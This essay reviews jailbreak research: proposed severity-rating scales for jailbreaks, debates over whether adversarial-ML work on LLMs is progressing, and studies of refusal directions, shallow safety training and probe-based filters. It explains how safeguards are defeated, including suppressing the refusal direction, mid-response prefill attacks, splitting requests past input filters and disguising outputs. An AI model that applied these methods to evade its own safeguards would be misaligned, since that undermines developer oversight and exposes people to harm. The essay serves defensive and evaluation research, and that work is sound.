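Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores can represent this if every point multiplies the risk by the same amount. If one point doubled the risk, a jailbreak with three more points would be eight times as risky. But Anthropic offers no evidence that a point of breadth raises the risk as much as a point of discoverability. The totals are better suited to sorting reports than to estimating harm until someone compares them with real attacks.

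*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a simple database attack like those in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic's main worked example uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In two versions, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. These jailbreaks get higher ratings than the one in the third version, where someone does the same thing today. The model behaves the same way, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

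A severity rating therefore needs a date, and it can change even if the company does nothing. A secret jailbreak could become more severe when someone posts it online, then less severe as other models gain the same capabilities.

Like the argument over Amazon's report, the example is incomplete because it rates the jailbreak by one thing the model found. Someone who used a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today would gain nothing from that result, but might find an unknown flaw with the same method tomorrow. The draft lets scorers raise a narrow jailbreak's rating if a particular output is dangerous enough. It would also need a rule for powerful methods that people have so far tried only on easy problems.

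The scale would not have produced an agreed rating for the June jailbreak. Anthropic said other models could do everything in the report, which implies no capability gain and a rating of CJS-0. Sacks said the jailbreak gave access to a cyberweapon, which would put it near the top of the scale. The scale would at least have made it clear that they disagreed about capability gain and needed to compare Fable 5 with other models. It also made Anthropic's main defense the first scoring rule. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic was a party to the dispute when it drafted the scale. Amazon's involvement offers only limited reassurance because it has invested so much in Anthropic.

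### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

By November 10, the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS and lists capability gains, scope and ease of deployment as criteria. These closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The fourth, discoverability, is missing from Ferreira's list, but the list comes from a headline, so the omission is weak evidence that the Forum dropped it.

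The clearest change is that the idea now has the support of the Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI and Meta weren't among the partners that Anthropic named in June. If rival companies use the same scale, a government could more easily compare reports about their models. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, whose models FAR.AI found much easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's, aren't members.

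### Who assigns the scores

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly it responds to a jailbreak, so it would often score jailbreaks of its own models. Publishing the scale would address Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that researchers can't see companies' criteria, but the company would still apply those criteria itself.

After June, companies have a stronger reason to want low ratings, because a high one could invite government action as well as bad publicity and a larger bounty payment. The rule against lowering a calculated level partly guards against underrating, but a scorer who wants a low total can still choose low scores on the axes. Arguing that another model can do the same thing would be enough, since that makes the capability gain zero.

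Other scorers would have interests too. Whoever finds a jailbreak benefits from a high rating, and a competitor or a government already in a dispute with the company might too. Anthropic has promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. That would help officials challenge a rating that was too low. Scores from an independent body, such as the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, would probably be more credible to everyone else.

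No one seems to have published a test of whether different people give the same jailbreak the same score. If two scorers agreed on each axis 80 percent of the time, and their disagreements were independent across axes, they would agree on all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). They would agree on the final level more often, because some differences would cancel out or be too small to change it. The Forum could measure agreement by having company staff, outside researchers and officials independently score the same set of reports. Scorers would probably disagree most on capability gain, since they have to know what every other public model could do at the time.

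Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) draws some lessons from CVSS, which rates how severe a software flaw is. It also discusses two later systems. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organization decide how urgently to act. Anthropic's draft combines parts of all three in one number. A very severe jailbreak known only to one trusted researcher could get the same total as a milder one that is widely available online, though the two call for different responses. Publishing the four scores next to the total would show the difference.

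### What researchers would get credit for

If conferences and bounty programs gave weight to severity, many attack papers would look less impressive. A paper can report a 95 percent success rate on requests whose answers are easy to find online, but an attack that unlocked nothing more would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. Another role-play variant would earn little unless it unlocked something new. That might discourage small variations on old attacks more than asking authors to show restraint would.

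But showing a large capability gain takes a lot of work. Researchers would have to get dangerous output from the model, compare it with what other tools can produce, and find experts to judge the difference. A university group could rarely do this without a company's help, and it might not be able to publish the evidence. Researchers who work with the companies would have an advantage, and their results would be harder for outsiders to check.

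Scoring discoverability could also reward people for making jailbreaks public. A jailbreak scores zero on that axis if a trusted finder keeps it confidential and gets the maximum score if it is public. If payment or recognition depended on the total score, someone who posted a jailbreak could get more credit than someone who reported it privately. Bounty programs could avoid this by using discoverability to decide how fast to respond, but not to set the reward.

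A severity score also doesn't measure what a jailbreak teaches researchers. Wei and colleagues used early attacks to explain why safety training fails, but most of those attacks would probably have scored near zero because the models they worked on could do little damage.

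## Does the research accumulate?

Research accumulates when later work depends on earlier findings. Later researchers may use a finding to build or measure something, or to predict a failure nobody has seen yet. They may also correct or explain the finding. A citation alone is weak evidence of dependence, because papers often cite work they could have done without. A better test is what would change in the later paper if the earlier finding were false.

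By this definition, a field can accumulate knowledge without making models safer, because researchers can understand a failure and still be unable to prevent it.

### The pessimistic case

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper by Rando and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that the research isn't accumulating. It argues that attacks on LLMs are less clearly defined than the older attacks on image classifiers, and harder to solve and evaluate. Jailbreak research faces six of the seven difficulties the paper lists. The exception is the difficulty of distinguishing one piece of training data from another, which matters mostly in privacy research.

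Their jailbreak case study begins with the lack of a formal definition of harm. Using an LLM to judge responses only leaves the definition to another model, and it can make a defense look better than it is. If a defense filters responses with a model similar to the judge, it will miss the same harmful responses the judge misses and may score almost perfectly.

They also explain why the pixel limit from image research has no equivalent for prompts. A classifier's right answer depends on the image, so if an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" is correct. Limiting the change to each pixel, for example to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, ensured that the picture still showed a cat. Bomb instructions are harmful whatever the prompt looks like, so there is no similar reason to limit the prompt. Without a limit, researchers can't compare two defenses against the same set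 of possible attacks.

The strongest attack is hard to find. Programs that search for jailbreaks usually aim for a substitute goal, such as getting the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as close to random and note that people still found stronger attacks than programs did.

The paper's wording became harsher as it moved toward formal publication. It was a preprint in February 2025, and a short version by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, appeared at a workshop that year. The workshop version warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress. The version in the ICML 2026 proceedings has a new, harsher title and warns that the work "may be failing". Its jailbreak case study cites nothing later than 2024, so the harsher title doesn't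 rest on newer evidence about jailbreaks. By the time of the ICML version, Rando and Carlini were both at Anthropic.

The text is also milder than the title. Rando and colleagues accept the objection that newer models may generally be harder to attack. They reply that the field may have reduced average failures but has barely improved the worst case, which matters more as models become more capable. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that real users' jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, and it disputes the idea of an escalating arms race. If most attempts are simple, stopping them prevents a lot of misuse, which is some reason to value the average case. But the complexity of these attempts is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do, so the worst case remains a concern.

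Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to recognize guacamole and also never mistake a cat for it, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless ones, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say. They also respond to the suggestion that layers of safeguards may be enough, arguing that outsiders can't test such systems properly.

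Rando and colleagues have less to say against the view that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They mainly respond by proposing that papers that aim to improve security should show a clear and immediate harm, and that papers that aim to improve understanding should study small, formally defined problems. If researchers can't solve the small problems, Rando and colleagues see little hope for the larger ones.

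### The call for measurable objectives

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, also from February 2025, reaches much the same conclusion. Its lead author, Leo Schwinn, had re-tested Circuit Breakers the year before. The paper warns that the field risks "treading water", and its definition of robustness shows what researchers lost when they moved from images to text. For a model f and an input x, the worst possible change in the output is

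δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), over every x′ in C(x).

Here C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how far the output moves. An attack that works gives a lower bound on δ*, because the worst case is at least that bad. A mathematical proof can give an upper bound, and the two bounds together give the range that contains the true value. For a chatbot, researchers have not agreed on d or C and have no practical proof, so they have only the lower bound from attacks. If those attacks are weak, the true vulnerability could be far greater than the bound.

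Both papers call for small, well-defined problems and say that closed models make results hard to reproduce. Schwinn and his coauthors also want academics to prioritize work on open models over setting records against commercial ones. They would also test one kind of harm at a time. Some benchmarks, for example, count copyright violations as safety failures, although not every developer trains its models to avoid them.

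The two groups worked separately but relied on some of the same evidence, including the 2024 study in which people broke defenses that had resisted automated attacks, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent sets of results would be. Schwinn and his coauthors promised to check their own arguments against the field's progress after a year or more, which few position papers do.

### Explanations of why safety training fails

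Researchers still explain jailbreaks by the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, conflicting aims and mismatched generalization. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applied them to models that accept images. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) set out to test mismatched generalization by combining attacks that a model resists individually. The continued use of these two causes is weak evidence of accumulation, since nearly any successful jailbreak fits one of them. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-cause account a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for particular failures as "insufficiently understood".

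A narrower explanation has been more productive. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reported that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the response follows from that beginning. This weakness helped explain several kinds of attack, and researchers can measure it by comparing a model's predictions before and after safety training at each position in the response.

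*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used such a measurement to explain why a new training method worked. On average across three models, the method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. That would account for why models trained with it better resisted attacks that get past the opening words.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explained why the training stays shallow. An LLM tends to continue in the direction of the text so far. Once the opening words of a refusal are in place, even a model with no safety training can predict much of what comes next, so training has little left to correct there. Suppose the model already gives the right next token a probability of more than 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues proved that the effect of a small change in the model's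 parameters on its predictions at that position is less than

C × √(2ε),

where C limits how strongly the parameters affect the model's raw scores. If ε is close to zero, training hardly changes the later tokens.

The proof is weaker in practice than it looks. Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities of around 0.5 in two Llama models, which makes ε about 0.5 and the limit about C × 1. That limit is too loose to rule anything out. They acknowledge that the measurements support only a weaker version of their assumption, but argue that 0.5 is high when a sentence could continue in many ways.

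The prediction they tested is better evidence for their explanation. If the explanation is right, an attacker should be able to turn a refusal into a harmful answer partway through a response, not only at the start. Their tests confirmed this, even after a long stretch of refusal. The attack requires editing the model's unfinished answer, which someone typing into an ordinary chat window can't do.

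This result also corrects the earlier work, because Lyu and colleagues conclude that making refusals deeper won't fully solve the problem. The correction may take time to spread. Five months later, in November 2026, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) still used depth as evidence that its training had persistently changed a model.

*EvalSafetyGap* adds that the evidence for shallow training comes from selected models, and that researchers shouldn't generalize details such as the location of refusal beyond the model versions they tested.

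### How models represent refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared models' average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they used the difference between these averages to find a single direction that controlled refusal. Suppressing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. A preliminary analysis also suggested that GCG, an attack from the previous year, works partly because its strings suppress this direction.

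The finding has held up in newer and smaller models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a direction that controls the opening words of a refusal in three of them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the direction as a measuring tool to study why models refuse less often when they have to answer a multiple-choice question. Its measurements would mean little if the original finding were false, so the paper relies on that finding in a way a citation count can't show.

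Later researchers have also found limits to the claim. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and typically found values of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. Suppressing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent on requests that models decline for other reasons. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that one direction can control refusal, but they contradict the idea that refusal consists of only one direction.

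A claim about languages held up less well. A 2025 study of 14 languages reported that the refusal direction from any language with good safety training worked in all the others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on one model with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Suppressing the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24 to 99 percent. But suppressing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from about 5 to 6 percent, and suppressing the Tajik direction raised it to 33 percent.

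In Bashkir and Tajik, the model already complied with about 90 percent of harmful requests, so compliance had little room to rise. Ivanova therefore calculated

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

The Bashkir direction had an effect of −1.30 on Bashkir itself. The figure is large because it divides a fall of only 16 percentage points by the 12 points of room above the starting rate. The finding that the direction did not transfer to English is more reliable, since compliance there had plenty of room to rise. Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary". The original study had mostly tested languages with good safety training, so the new result narrows its claim without contradicting most of its data.

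### Attack methods as test tools

At the company Reflection AI, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*) built a detector that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. They needed many examples of misuse, so they had an LLM agent attack other models and combined it with PAIR, Best-of-N and persuasion strategies from a 2024 paper. Published attack methods thus supplied training data for a defense.

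PAIR was also the baseline for the new agent. The agent needed 30 queries per objective to succeed on half of 100 harmful objectives, while PAIR needed 131. With 256 queries, the agent succeeded on 84 percent and PAIR on 54 percent. This weakens the complaint that automated search is close to random. But Alfano and colleagues tested their own agent on their own company's model, against a method from 2023, and the comparison didn't include people.

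Other researchers build on negative results. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons consistently found no single best defense, so it systematically tests combinations. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) reports weaknesses in defenses that group related queries to spot someone refining an attack. Developers are only beginning to consider these defenses, so they can learn about the weaknesses before relying on them. However, the team attacked only its own version, and a company's version might behave differently.

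### Filters that companies adopted

The clearest practical use of published research is in filters. Anthropic staff looked for weaknesses in the company's 2025 classifiers (Cunningham et al., January 2026) and found that attackers could split a request into pieces to get past the input filter, or disguise the answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that read it without the question. They replaced the input filter with one that reads the answer together with the question, then added a cheaper first stage to cut costs. The table shows how often paid attackers found a serious vulnerability, defined as a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

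| System | Attackers' queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 |
| Same idea in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |

The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally hard to break, a split at least this favorable to the new one would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find. Attackers found four against the 2025 design, after 27 hours on average, and one against its replacement, after 100 hours.

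The work also confirmed an academic finding, reported by Souly and colleagues and by Nikolić and colleagues, that jailbreaks can make a model worse at its task. When Anthropic applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, a much stronger model than those teams had tested, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other.

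The final system added linear probes, small classifiers that need very little extra compute because they read activations the model has already produced. The system flagged 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, and over 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. But according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty program used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version.

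In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind drew on Anthropic's work and other published probe designs. They found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and designed new versions to fix this. Their findings informed filters that Google has since put into Gemini. A negative result from academic research also helped the company describe the limits of its product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and cite Nasr and colleagues for the view that doing so may be impossible.

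Alfano and colleagues built on both companies' papers. Their probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 percent for an LLM that read the text, when both were set to flag at most 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless conversations. They also report that the probe would have cut the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks on their model from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. That figure comes from replaying recorded attacks, so the attackers could not adjust to the probe. Three companies had worked on the design of the filters by November, but this test still had the weakness that Nasr and colleagues had warned about a year earlier.

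### Whether formal problems would help

The image research offers a test of the remedy both position papers recommend. A limit on pixel changes gave researchers the same problem to solve, so they could show that adversarial training worked to a measurable degree and that many other defenses didn't. In some cases they could prove that no attack within the limit would succeed.

It is less clear that this protected anyone. *Ares* (2022) argued that the standard attacker in this research failed to motivate people who build machine-learning systems. It cites a survey in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to address them, and one respondent said the threat "looks futuristic". The survey is evidence of what practitioners thought, not of actual attacks. Still, a real attacker has no reason to limit changes to 8 steps per pixel, and Rando and colleagues admit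 that even this limited problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

The research also had a purpose besides protecting products. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also describes robustness as a measure of progress in machine learning, because tiny changes that barely affect people could reduce an otherwise excellent classifier's accuracy to chance. By that standard, the research could succeed without preventing any attacks.

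Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length as a possible formal problem for LLMs. A defense that failed against 20 added tokens would certainly fail against an attacker with no limit, so the test could easily rule out bad defenses, but one that passed might still fail in an ordinary conversation. A formal problem is more useful when its limits match a real need. One example is the program that searches every response for a stored secret, because both the secret and the failure have exact definitions. Another is measuring how much accuracy a jailbroken model loses on questions with known answers, though this doesn't test whether a defense works.

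### Understanding failures and preventing them

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can immediately use knowledge of the refusal direction to attack it. Joad and colleagues found that refusal involves many directions, but suppressing one was enough to remove most safety refusals. Young (2026) found in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder in newer releases.

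Turning the same knowledge into a defense is harder. *Minionese* (2026) describes evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. This suggests that a filter could read the harmfulness signal even when refusal fails. But Rando and colleagues had warned that detectors based on internal activations could be broken, as Carlini and Wagner broke image detectors in 2017. Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield, a defense that used two signals from a model's activations, fits that warning.

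Explanations of shallow safety training haven't produced a dependable fix either. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists several explanations that point to the same weakness, including safety's dependence on the first few tokens or on a small set of neurons, and still calls deep alignment "an open challenge". Lyu and colleagues used their explanation to train models to return to a refusal after harmful text appears anywhere in the response. This training made their own attack less effective, but they describe the method as an initial version.
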